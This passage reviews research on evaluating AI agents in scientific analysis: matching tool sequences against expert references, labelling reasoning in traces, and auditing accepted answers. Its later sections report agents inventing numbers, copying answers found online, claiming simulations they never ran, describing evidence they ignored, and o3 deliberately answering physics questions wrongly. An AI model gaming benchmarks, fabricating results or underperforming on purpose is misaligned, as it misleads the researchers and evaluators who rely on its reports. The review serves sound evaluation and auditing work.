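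Across all 13 models, the correlation between accuracy and any-order match is about 0.69. Most of that comes from the difference between strong and weak models. Among the six models with accuracy above 50%, the correlation is roughly zero, although six models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Feng and colleagues argue that exact match and parameter accuracy show where the bottleneck is, because an unneeded transformation early in the analysis can ruin everything after it. That must happen in some runs, but GPT-5 was 22 points more accurate than GPT-4o despite scoring almost the same on both measures, so at least one of them must have a different bottleneck.

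Failed tool calls may explain part of the mismatch. Of the four models whose errors the researchers classified in the same study, GPT-5 made the most, mainly by giving tools invalid inputs. It still had the highest accuracy, so it presumably corrected many of these errors. Each failed attempt adds a call that the expert didn't make, and a single extra call can prevent an exact match.

Agents can also choose the expert's tools and still get the wrong answer. On the colour-image tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 used 89.0% of the expert's tools but answered only 55.9% of the questions correctly. Some of these tools are AI models that detect objects or classify scenes, and the researchers found that these models could give wrong output even when the agent had picked the same tool as the expert.

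### Right answers with very few calls

LLaMA-4 made 0.29 times as many tool calls as the expert, or one or two per task, but was still slightly more accurate than GPT-4o. The mismatch between tool use and accuracy is larger on the 88 tasks that use processed data, such as maps of temperature or rainfall. LLaMA-4 answered 60.2% of these correctly with 8.9% of the expert's tools, while DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 50.0% correctly with 73.5%.

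Blind guessing would explain only part of LLaMA-4's 44.9% on Earth-Bench if each question has four options, since the chance score would then be 25%. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of options for each question, but they describe the benchmark as multiple choice and grade the letter chosen, from A to D, which points to four.

Informed guessing could explain more of LLaMA-4's correct answers. Feng and colleagues gave several mainstream models only the question and the name of the data folder, with no tools, and the models answered about 37% correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that the benchmark is fair, since no model could answer everything from memory. It also means that a model can get more than a third of the questions right without opening a file. LLaMA-4's score without tools may differ from 37%, but if it is close, the model's few tool calls added only about 20 correct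 answers. It would have got most of the others by guessing rather than by analysing the data.

A run with no tool calls can be a failure to answer rather than a guess. GPT-5 made no calls on 25 tasks and got only 8% of them right, far below chance, probably because it gave no usable answer in most of these runs.

The match score is useful here because LLaMA-4 and GPT-4o would rank level on accuracy alone. An evaluator who saw 44.9% accuracy with a 16.5% match would know to read the successful runs.

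Ma and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting their multiple-choice questions as open ones and failing any run that made no tool call. A low match can still go with good answers under these rules. They report Pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds:

| Model | Runs that used all the reference tools | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 36.8% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.4% | 64% |
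| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.4% | 63% |

GPT-4.1 generated the *EO-Gym* reference runs, and people then checked the ones in the test set. A model that tends to work the way GPT-4.1 does could match these runs more often without being better at the analysis. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a different company, has the highest match of the three, so this similarity can't be the whole explanation.

### Making agents follow the expert

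Agents that moved closer to the expert's sequence did not always answer more accurately. Feng and colleagues ran every task a second time with a short description of the solution steps added to the question. Any-order match rose for all 13 models, but accuracy rose for only seven, fell for five and stayed the same for one. Kimi K2's match rose from 71.0% to 78.9% and its accuracy from 50.6% to 56.7%. GPT-5's match rose by 2.7 points while its accuracy fell by 3.6. That drop amounts to nine tasks and could be noise, but LLaMA-4, Mistral and Qwen-Plus also lost between 4 and 7 points of accuracy each.

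Xu and colleagues went further and trained a small model to write plans based on the expert solutions. The agent's main model then carried out the plan. On 46 Earth-Bench tasks that the planner had not seen in training, the results were:

| Main model | Exact match without and with the planner | Accuracy without and with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.4% → 26.1% | 6.5% → 17.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.3% → 42.9% | 26.1% → 32.6% |
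| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.6% → 30.8% | 37.0% → 35.5% |

Exact match rose by about 23 to 25 points for all three models. Accuracy rose for two of them and fell slightly for the third, but with only 46 tasks, each answer changes accuracy by about two points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy of 6.5% is far below chance on four options, so many of its runs must have ended without a valid answer. The planner may have helped mainly by helping more runs finish.

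Training an agent to reproduce an expert's sequence of tools also makes a high match weaker evidence that the agent understands why the expert chose those tools.

Liu and colleagues found a case where an agent used more of the expert's tools but answered fewer questions correctly. They organised the Earth-Bench tools into five categories and compared two ways of showing them to Qwen3-32B. When the agent had to open a category to see the tools inside, it used 50.2% of the expert's tools and answered 33.1% of the questions correctly. When it could see every tool's name from the start, it used 58.1% of the expert's tools and answered 25.8% correctly. The researchers think the longer list left the model less room to reason. The difference in accuracy is about 17 tasks, so chance could account for some of it. Both versions scored higher on both measures than the original set-up, which puts every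 tool's full description in the prompt.

### TerraBench

*TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared tool use with answers on much longer tasks. The benchmark has 403 tasks in fields such as weather, air quality and agriculture, and the reference runs average about 61 steps. An AI agent produced each reference run by following detailed workflow instructions, and people then reviewed and cleaned the run.

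Nguyen and colleagues line up the agent's calls with the reference calls and count a match if the two tools are the same or belong to the same group. These matches make up 30% of their tool-use score, and correct inputs make up 20%. Overlap in tool groups, step order and call validity count for 15% each, and successful execution counts for the remaining 5%. The answer score is the average share of required values that fall within the tolerance.

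| Model | Tool-use score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 22.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 41.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.2 | 1.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues take the gap between the columns as evidence that agents can organise a workflow better than they can produce correct numbers. But the size of the gap doesn't mean much, because the tool-use score gives partial credit at every step, whereas one mistake among 61 steps can make the final answer wrong. Comparing models is safer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost identical tool-use scores, but GPT-5.5 got about 60% more of the values right. GPT-5.5 was also nearly level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on answers, despite scoring 14 points lower on tool use.

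Some of the lowest answer scores are also largely due to formatting errors. The agent must give its answer in a strict machine-readable format, so it could carry out the right steps and still score zero. Of Qwen3.5-9B's failed tasks, 97.0% had a wrong or missing format.

Across the runs, the tool measures correlated weakly to moderately with a version of the answer score that gives partial credit. The correlation was 0.36 for matched steps, 0.36 for order, 0.33 for overlap in tool groups and 0.19 for correct inputs. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in that score.

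The low correlation for inputs is surprising, since a wrong date range or threshold can spoil a result even with the right tools. Wrong inputs also appeared in at least 69.5% of failed tasks for every model whose failures the researchers analysed, while only 27.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed tasks involved the wrong tool. The measure's design probably weakens the correlation. It covers only calls that line up with a reference call, so a model that matches just a few easy steps can score well. GPT-5.4 had the highest input score, 54.1, although it matched only 23.9% of the reference steps.

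In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues fitted a statistical model that uses the measures together to predict whether a run got every required value right. The model reached an AUROC of 0.803. Another measure of fit, McFadden's pseudo-R², was only 0.160 on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average success rate and 1 is perfect.

The 0.803 has the same weakness as the pooled predictions from run length, because it comes from a mixture of models and tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had a tool-use score of 1.5 and an answer score of 0.9, so any measure that distinguishes Llama from Claude Sonnet 4.6 will appear to predict success.

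The same appendix reports the effect of randomly changing the weights in the tool-use score 1,000 times. The order of the models hardly changed, and the same models always came first and last. The ranking therefore depends little on the exact weights, but a stable ranking can still be a poor guide to the quality of the analysis.

### The same model on the same task

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) removes the effects of model strength and task difficulty. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks involve applications such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases, and only some resemble scientific analysis. In 515 cases, a model succeeded at a task on some attempts and failed on others, and Lee could analyse 488 of these.

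There is no expert sequence in this study. For each task, Lee collects the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. To avoid comparing a model with itself, the collection leaves out runs by models from the same family. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of tools in either:

$\dfrac{|\mathrm{set}(A) \cap C|}{|\mathrm{set}(A) \cup C|}$

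where $C$ is the usual set of tools. Unlike any-order match, this measure penalises additional tools. If $C$ were the expert's five tools in the gene example, the agent would share four of them and add *summarise* and *plot*, for a score of 4/7, or 0.57.

Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.077. The difference was 0.053 after adjusting for run length, and 0.036 when Lee counted only general-purpose tools to exclude obvious choices, such as using a Notion tool for a Notion task. Departing from the usual set of tools is therefore linked to failure even when the model and the task are the same.

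The link between success and closeness to the usual set of tools is too weak for judging individual runs. Successful attempts were closer to the usual set in 59.8% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Measures that accounted for tool order gave similar but weaker results.

Lee also argues that departures cause failure. The gap between successful and failed runs stayed close to zero until the second half of a run. A call outside the usual set also raised the chance that the next call would be outside it by 22.7 percentage points. Lee sees this as a gradual drift in which each unusual step makes another more likely.

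The same results could be explained if the drift is a symptom of failure rather than a cause. Suppose an agent misreads a table halfway through a task. It gets strange results, tries other tools to find out why, and eventually fails. Its tool use would look normal at first and unusual later, but the misreading would have caused the failure. Agents also tend to call the same tool several times in a row, for instance to read a series of files, and this alone would make unusual calls cluster. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could affect both tool use and success, and proposes an experiment that would reset some runs partway through and leave others alone.

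The practical benefit is also uncertain until someone does that experiment. Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-scoring third of runs at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate assumes that a restarted run would use tools as successful runs do, and that this would make it succeed more often.

### Is one reference sequence enough?

The main objection to sequence matching is that a task can have several valid solutions, and a single reference penalises all but one of them. In Earth-Bench, for example, the tool *calc_batch_image_mean_mean* finds the average of a set of images' mean values in a single call. An agent can get the same number by calling *calc_batch_image_mean* and then *mean*, but it would get no credit for the step if the expert used the single tool.

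Other alternatives are harder to judge. The benchmark has six tools that estimate land surface temperature by different methods. They need different satellite measurements and can give different results. One tool may therefore be as good as another for some data and wrong for other data, and a list of tool names doesn't show which is the case.

The *EO-Gym* results suggest that alternatives to the reference tools are common. In the main test, agents saw only the tools relevant to the task. In another, they saw all 35 tools and received raw results instead of checked ones. Between the first test and the second, the share of GPT-4.1-mini's runs that used every reference tool fell from 69.7% to 42.9%, but its Pass@3 went from 64% to 65%. The simplest explanation is that the agent found other tools that worked, although the switch to raw results may also have affected these figures.

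Defenders of a single reference can reply that some steps have no substitute. For example, p-values must be calculated before they can be adjusted. The Earth-Bench test with added guidance also suggests that different plans explain only part of the disagreement. If agents usually missed the expert's tools because they had chosen another good plan, describing the expert's plan should have closed much of the gap, but GPT-5's match rose only from 68.7% to 71.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's barely changed. However, the descriptions averaged only about 150 characters, so the agents still had plenty of freedom in choosing tools for each step.

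Evaluators can make the comparison fairer by writing several references and scoring each run against the closest one. This handles known alternatives well, but it takes a lot of work. The expert solutions for Earth-Bench already total 71,664 lines of code with one solution per task. Each additional reference also needs careful review, because if it leaves out an important check, every agent that skips that check would still get full marks.

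Matching by tool group, as TerraBench does, takes less work. It would treat the two ways of averaging images as equivalent if their tools were in the same group. But it can hide real mistakes. In the gene example, a benchmark might reasonably put *summarise* and *quality_check* in one group for inspecting data. The agent's call to *summarise* would then count as the missing check, and its score would rise from 4/5 to 5/5.

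Groups also don't help when the reference contains steps that the task never required. The TerraBench reference runs were based on instructions to make maps or plots, but the tested agents don't see those instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only about 1.3% of its calls for visualisation, so it probably lost some credit for omitting maps and plots that had no effect on the numerical results.

Lee's method takes the usual tools from successful runs, so it doesn't need an expert. On 58% of the tasks with enough successes to analyse, those runs used similar tools. On the rest, they had less in common, and a set built from the majority may leave out tools used in a good but less common solution. The method also treats every accepted answer as a success. If six out of ten accepted runs in the gene example had skipped the quality check, the usual set would leave out *quality_check*, and an agent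 would lose points for running it.

A better reference for the gene task would list the steps that the answer depends on and only the ordering that matters. The quality check and normalisation must come before the test, in either order, and the adjustment must come after it. Plots and summaries could go anywhere without affecting the score. The evaluator could then accept any tool that performs a required step, but would have to check each call's inputs and results to know whether the step was done.

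## Coding the reasoning in execution traces

A list of tool calls shows which steps an agent took, but not how it interpreted or used the results. To study this across many traces, researchers label each step by its role in the reasoning, such as proposing a hypothesis or testing one. They then search the labelled traces for patterns, such as a test result the agent never used.

Materials scientists N. M. Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and their colleagues published a large study of this kind in April 2026. They conclude that agents can carry out scientific workflows but do not reason scientifically, and that better scaffolds alone cannot fix this. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, Krishnan says that even when the evidence against an idea is clear, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". The study has some strong evidence of bad reasoning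 in individual runs, but its best-known percentages are easy to misread.

### The tasks and the agents

The study covers eight domains in chemistry, materials science and physics. In four, the agent mainly has to carry out a workflow: operate an atomic force microscope, place a molecule on a model of a surface, run a molecular simulation, or train a program to predict a property of materials. In three others, it has to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the resistors in a circuit. In the eighth, it plans how to synthesise a molecule within a budget.

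The team ran three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, in two simple scaffolds. One scaffold, ReAct, has the model write down its thoughts before each action. The other uses the model's built-in format for tool calls and doesn't ask for any explanation. The whole study has more than 25,000 runs. These are some of the success rates, with ReAct first and tool calling second:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
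|---|---|---|---|
| Place a molecule on a surface | 100% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Train a program to predict a property | 73% / 100% | 73% / 53% | 0% / 80% |
| Plan a synthesis (easiest level) | 85% / 88% | 75% / 85% | 5% / 78% |
| Work out a circuit | 73% / 73% | 0% / 0% | 20% / 47% |
| Identify a molecule (harder level) | 39% / 23% | 2% / 3% | 3% / 7% |
| Identify ions (hardest level) | 28% / 22% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 2% |

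Scores on the workflow tasks are often high. With the microscope, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded every time at the easiest level but never at the two hardest.

### From a trace to a graph

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling. It read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and gave each step one or more labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A claim or best guess that the agent could later revise |
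| Test | An action that seeks new information, such as an experiment or a database search |
| Evidence | Whatever a tool returns |
| Judgement | An interpretation that goes beyond repeating a result |
| Commitment | A point where the agent has settled on an answer without full support and won't revise it |

Other labels mark the final answer and routine actions such as copying a file. The study lists "update" among its labels, but in the instructions to the labelling model, an update is a link between an old hypothesis and its revised version.

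In a second pass, the model added links between the labelled steps. A hypothesis can lead to a test, a test produces evidence, and evidence can inform a judgement or contradict a hypothesis. The model had to support every label and link with a quotation from the trace. The steps and links form a graph that a program can search for particular patterns.

The following trace comes from a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. The hydrogen spectrum shows how many hydrogen atoms produce each signal. An isopropyl group has two identical CH₃ groups, whose six hydrogens produce a single signal.

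| What the agent did | Label | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed that the molecule was a certain isopropyl ester | Hypothesis | |
| Simulated the spectrum of that ester | Test | Tests the hypothesis |
| Received a signal from six hydrogens, where the measured spectrum has three | Evidence | Comes from the test |
| Wrote that the molecule was therefore not an isopropyl ester | Judgement | Contradicts the hypothesis |
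| Wrote that simulations can be wrong and that the evidence as a whole still supported the ester | Judgement | Informs the commitment |
| Settled on the ester | Commitment | |
| Submitted the ester | Final answer | |

The graph has a link marking a contradiction of the hypothesis but no link to a revised hypothesis, so the program counts it as a contradiction without repair. The label is fair here, because the agent had correctly ruled out its own answer. The agent also cited a signal split into four peaks as support for the ester, when the matching hydrogen in an isopropyl group would give seven.

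The other patterns are defined in the same way. An untested claim is a hypothesis with no link to a test. Ignored evidence is a tool result with no link to anything the agent later concluded. Revision after refutation requires evidence against a hypothesis, followed by a new hypothesis.

### What the percentages measure

Science News puts the number of labelled runs at 619, a small part of the 25,000. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of them and made untested claims in 53%. They revised a hypothesis after evidence refuted it in 26%. In the workflow tasks, where scores are often high, they ignored evidence in 82% of runs. The three models differed a great deal:

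| Share of runs with the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction without repair | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| No revised hypothesis in the whole run | 57% | 78% | 82% |

A passage in the study's appendix gives much lower figures for revision after refutation than the table does, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o. The table's figures are more likely to be right, because they fit the overall 26%.

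The 68% is the share of runs in which an agent ignored at least one result, not the share of results ignored. If each run had 15 tool results and the agent had an independent chance of about 7% of ignoring each one, 68% of runs would include an ignored result. Agents that collect more evidence have more chances to ignore some. This probably explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest scores and tended to make the most tool calls, had the worst figure.

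The 26% is also a share of all runs, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis and it had no reason to revise. A better measure would be how often agents revise when they meet a contradiction, but the table allows only a rough estimate. If no run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both a revision and an unrepaired contradiction, the model revised in 41 of every 64 runs with a contradiction, or 64%. Some runs probably had both, so the true figure is uncertain, but "26% of the time" understates how often this model revised its hypothesis when it had a reason to.

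Ignored evidence also includes results that hardly matter, because the labelling instructions require the evidence label for every tool result, even a message that a file has been saved. In the invented gene example, the agent made a plot and then adjusted its p-values. If the plot had no effect on what it did next, the run would count as having ignored evidence. The run would get the same label if the agent had made the serious mistake of carrying on after *summarise* showed a spoiled sample. Gogleva and colleagues could separate these cases because they knew which results ruled out a rival fault.

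Routine workflows are especially likely to be misjudged. An agent that places a molecule on a surface correctly at the first attempt has no hypothesis to revise, but not revising one still counts as a breakdown in reasoning. The 82% figure for workflow tasks may therefore reflect how the labels are defined more than how the agents reason. Some workflow runs do show bad reasoning. In one molecular simulation, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file, kept using the wrong path through several failed runs, and then blamed the heating rate.

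### How far people agreed with the labels

Three experts reviewed the labels that the model assigned to 25 traces and accepted 95.7% of the labels. That is a good result for those labels, but ignored evidence is identified by missing links, and a reviewer who approves the links in a graph may not notice that another is missing.

The labelling procedure could also leave out links that belong in the graph. The model had instructions to omit uncertain links. It also processed only 20 messages at a time, so it may have missed cases where an agent returned to a result much later. Runs in which agents identified ions averaged 39 messages from the agent alone. Missing links would make ignored evidence look more common than it was.

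The experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of items, barely more than chance would produce. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 96% of the labels would agree on $0.96^2 + 0.04^2$ ≈ 92.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.067, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team points out that kappa is low when nearly all labels are correct, and prefers an adjusted version that gives 0.853. The adjusted version is a reasonable measure of how often the experts agreed, but the low kappa still means that when one expert rejected a label, the others usually didn't. One expert rejected 13% of the links and another only 0.2%.

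A sounder check would have people label some traces from scratch, without seeing the model's graph, and compare how many runs have each pattern.

### Continuing from earlier runs

The team also tested whether agents would do better if they started from part of a successful run. They inserted either the first one or two steps of an earlier run, or all but the last one or two, into the agent's history. They reran the tool calls so that the results were current, and didn't tell the agent that the steps came from another run. Other agents received steps from failed runs. Each condition had 15 attempts per task.

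In the workflow tasks, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise its success rate. When the agent had to identify molecules or ions or plan a synthesis, early steps made little difference, and its success rate rose only when it received almost the whole run.

The team sees this as evidence that the problem lies in the model, because even good examples of reasoning don't fix it. But the first two steps of identifying a molecule may only involve requesting a spectrum, which the agent would have done anyway. A human chemist wouldn't gain much from them either. And a successful run missing only its last step may already contain the answer, so the late improvement doesn't show much about reasoning.

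Agents that received nearly all of a failed attempt to identify a molecule or ions succeeded at most 12% of the time, while the success rate for training a program to predict a property stayed at 40% or more. Agents in the identification tasks rarely recovered, perhaps because they accepted the mistaken reasoning they were given as their own. In the ion task, recovery may also have been harder because the repeated tool calls would have used up some of the limited sample.

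The team also reports pass^k, the probability that all of $k$ runs succeed. In the tasks where agents had to work out something hidden, it fell below 0.1 by the fourth run. When the team inserted early steps from successful runs, it fell below 0.05 after four to six runs. These are poor results for anyone who needs a dependable agent, but they don't show a separate fault in reasoning. The team took those steps from tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. On a task with a 50% success rate, the probability of four successes in a row is $0.5^4$ ≈ 0.06, whatever causes the failures.

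### Is it the model or the scaffold?

The claim that better scaffolds can't solve the problem rests mainly on a statistical analysis of success rates. The team first wrote multiple-choice questions for each domain. Some tested knowledge and others tested reasoning, and the answers gave each model two ability scores per domain. The team then fitted a formula for the probability of success, $p$. In simplified form, it is

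$\log \dfrac{p}{1-p} = \beta + \lambda_e K + \psi_e R + \gamma_s + \alpha_e + \tau_t$

where $K$ and $R$ are the model's knowledge and reasoning scores, $\gamma_s$ is the effect of the scaffold, $\alpha_e$ is the effect of the task environment and its difficulty level (its scope), and $\tau_t$ is the effect of the individual task. The weights $\lambda_e$ and $\psi_e$ can differ between environments.

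Reasoning ability explains 41.4% of the variance the formula accounts for, task environment and scope explain 30.1%, and the scaffold explains 1.5%. The study's summary attributes the 41.4% to the base model. An appendix gives slightly different shares: 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together, 32.5% for environment and scope, and 20.7% for the individual task.

These shares depend on which models and scaffolds the study compared. The three models differed greatly in strength and both scaffolds were simple, so it is not surprising that the models made more difference. But on CORE-Bench, changing only the scaffold nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score.

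The formula also obscures a large scaffold effect in the study's data. GPT-OSS-120B always succeeded at placing a molecule on a surface when it used tool calling, but never when it used ReAct. On the harder molecule-identification tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with ReAct. The formula gives each scaffold one effect that applies to all three models, so opposite effects partly cancel. None of the eight versions of the formula compared in the study lets the scaffold's effect vary by model. Formatting problems probably caused some of GPT-OSS-120B's failures, because 41% of its traces had malformed messages.

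With only three models, the analysis also can't separate reasoning ability from the models' other differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored highest on most sets of questions, but it also made far fewer formatting errors.

The team labelled only ReAct runs, so the labelled graphs can't be used to tell whether the scaffold changes how agents reason. Experts also marked a separate set of 773 traces by hand, and this set includes both scaffolds. For most of the markers, such as loops and invented facts, the choice of model made more difference than the scaffold. However, the number of times a marker is applied depends on how much an agent writes. With ReAct, experts marked wrong reasoning 319 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 184 times for GPT-4o, even though Claude had much better results. Claude had also stated its reasoning far more often, with 392 marked statements against 69.

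### Whether written reasoning shows the reasoning used

All of these labels depend on what the agent wrote. An agent can use a result without mentioning it, and the graph will then show that result as ignored. It can also write that it used a result when the result had no influence on its answer.

In one of the study's examples, the agent's text and actions differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a list of 20 molecules with the right chemical formula, including the correct answer. It wrote that it was looking at the list and would focus on molecules with a certain group of atoms. It then tested a molecule with 16 carbon atoms, although every molecule on the list has 18. The labelling model classified the list as ignored evidence, which seems right, but a reader relying on the agent's description would think it had used the list.

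*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a clearer case. The study gave models a probability problem that required a computer simulation but no way to run one. The models recognised that they needed a simulation, and some then reported results from one they had never run.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that even models trained to reason step by step are doing what their text describes. Science News reports his comparison with a fitness trainer on the phone, who can hear a client's grunts but can't tell whether the client is exercising. Models sometimes write correct steps and a wrong answer, or the reverse, and models trained on nonsensical steps can still give correct answers. These findings show that the text can be unreliable, but it may still be useful, especially in an agent's trace, where tool calls independently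 record many of the steps.

A more direct test of whether an agent uses its data is to change the data and see if the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reversed the data to support a different answer. On ten tasks about genes, agents followed the reversed data in 58% of runs. When the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, the figure rose to 93%. The agents could therefore analyse the data, but often relied on what they already knew about the genes instead. Without any data, they answered 87% of these questions correctly with the gene names and 27% without them.

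An agent sometimes has good reason to stick to its background knowledge when the data contradict it. If the effect of a well-known gene appears reversed, a careful analyst might suspect that someone had swapped the sample labels. But the analyst should report the conflict instead of giving the textbook answer as if it came from the data.

A second kind of test changes the conditions after the agent has given its explanation. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes a coding agent that tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in simulated data. In 4 of 20 runs, its result looked right but was based on incorrect reasoning that failed when conditions changed. The same happened in 4 of 8 runs with two other models. The samples are small, but the evidence they provide about the reasoning doesn't depend on how a labeller interprets the text.

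### Newer models

Several generations of newer models have since overtaken those tested in the April study. The study included GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, so Science News was not quite right to say that the benchmark had yet to be tried with such models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer. But the study included none of the stronger reasoning models that now lead scientific benchmarks.

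Filbry and colleagues found that a reasoning mode makes a large difference to how well models revise their beliefs. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model had to find out which class a protein belonged to, and after each result it stated a probability for every class. The correct update follows Bayes' rule:

$p_k(\theta) \propto p(y_k \mid \theta)\, p_{k-1}(\theta)$

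The new probability of class $\theta$ is proportional to its old probability times the probability of result $y_k$ if $\theta$ is the correct class. For example, if two classes are equally likely and a result is four times as probable under the first as under the second, the probability of the first should rise from 50% to 80%.

Without a reasoning mode, every model's final probability for the true class was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner. On the harder version that needed a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro also matched the ideal reasoner once it could run code.

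This is good evidence that a failure to revise beliefs isn't built into language models. But the task was much easier than research in that the prompt included all the relevant probabilities and an instruction to update each time, whereas an agent in the April study had to recognise unprompted that a result mattered.

Other evidence suggests that newer agents correct themselves in longer projects. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote studies, shared their code and reviewed each other's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. Calculating a rate of revision would require knowing how many of the other 42 had made mistakes. Others could also check the agents' claims by running the code, which may have encouraged corrections.

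*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) came closest to repeating the April study with a newer model. It adapted that study's labels for agents running GPT-5.5, which had to work out why a computer model of materials favoured certain crystal structures. Of an ordinary planning agent's labelled steps, 83% were tests and none updated a belief.

The researchers then gave the same model a scaffold that keeps a register of hypotheses. The agent must state a probability for each one and can change it only by attaching evidence. It can call a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above, and refuted at 0.2 or below. With this scaffold, the agent changed its belief after evidence 78% of the time. In one case, it gave a plausible textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, lowered that to 0.14 after tests, and rejected the explanation.

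This is weak evidence against the claim that scaffolds can't repair the problem, because belief updates were labeled differently for the two agents. The scaffold has a tool for updating beliefs, and every successful use of it automatically counted as a belief update. The planning agent had no such tool, so its updates counted only if another language model found them in its text. It may have made updates that didn't appear there. The comparison also has only three runs per condition and doesn't test whether the register led to better answers.

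The register does make it easier for a person to see what led the agent to change its conclusions, and to notice when nothing did. Across the three tasks, the agent ended up supporting every hypothesis it had initially given a probability above 0.7. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well from the start, or may not have tested them hard enough.

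## Finding shortcuts and invalid methods behind accepted answers

Auditors also search traces for accepted answers that did not come from a sound analysis, by comparing the agent's account of a successful run with the code it ran and the files it saved. They have found many such answers. The individual cases are often more convincing than the overall rates that audits report, partly because those rates tend to combine cheating with ordinary bad statistics.

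### Searching thousands of traces

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. They then searched 1,634 traces from three of the benchmarks: CORE-Bench, SciCode (programming problems from science) and AssistantBench (questions that require browsing the web). They used Docent, a program in which a language model reads each trace and answers a question about it. The questions covered breaking instructions, misusing tools, recovering from errors, checking results, meeting obstacles such as a crashed browser, and taking shortcuts. They started with a simple version of each question and refined it, usually into a full decision procedure.

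The search found shortcuts on all three benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, instead of rerunning the paper's code, some agents took a result from text already in the files, guessed it from general knowledge, or put invented numbers into a script that had failed. On AssistantBench, agents came across the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. In two of the three cases the researchers describe individually, the agent continued without using the answer it had found. Kirgis and colleagues later cited this study as showing that agents copied the answers, which can't be true of all eight cases.

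A more common fault was answering without enough evidence. For example, an agent looking for the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar might find the nearest bar and state, without checking, that it is accessible. Docent flagged this fault in 67.0% of failed AssistantBench runs and 44.7% of successful ones. People who checked 49 of the flagged runs agreed with 87% of the flags. If the flags on successful runs were equally reliable, about 39% of the accepted answers had a gap in their evidence, not counting any gaps that Docent missed.

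People did not check the flags for shortcuts in the same way. The examples therefore show that agents take shortcuts, but not how often.

The search also exposed a mistake in a scaffold supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The scaffold showed the model worked examples that included tasks from the test itself, a problem the scores alone would not have revealed. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold and had to discard the results.

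### What people infer from a score

Kirgis and colleagues describe three things people infer from a benchmark score: that the agent has the ability the benchmark is meant to test, that this ability will be useful in real work, and that the agent is safe to use. They argue that checking all three requires traces.

A score overstates an agent's ability if the agent looks up answers, takes shortcuts or tampers with the grading program. It understates ability if a tool is missing, the grader is too strict (as on CORE-Bench), or the model refuses the task or fails on purpose. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would count against it.

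An agent that performs well on a benchmark may still be of little use in practice. According to a study that Kirgis and colleagues cite, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the coding solutions that passed the well-known benchmark SWE-bench. Some solutions were hard to read or did not follow the project's standards. In data analysis, an agent could similarly report the right number but leave a script that nobody else can run.

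Safety is a separate matter because an agent can do damage on the way to a correct answer. For example, an agent that overwrote the only copy of the raw measurements and then reported the right result would get full marks from a grader that checks only the result.

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes data. To estimate how much shortcuts inflate a score, the auditor must also know how often the search raises false alarms and how often it misses shortcuts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend having people label runs that weren't used to write the search question. The auditor also needs the full task instructions, since reading a results file may be forbidden in one task and expected in another. The auditor should also compare successful runs with failed ones, because shortcuts that occur only in failed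 runs can't have raised the score.

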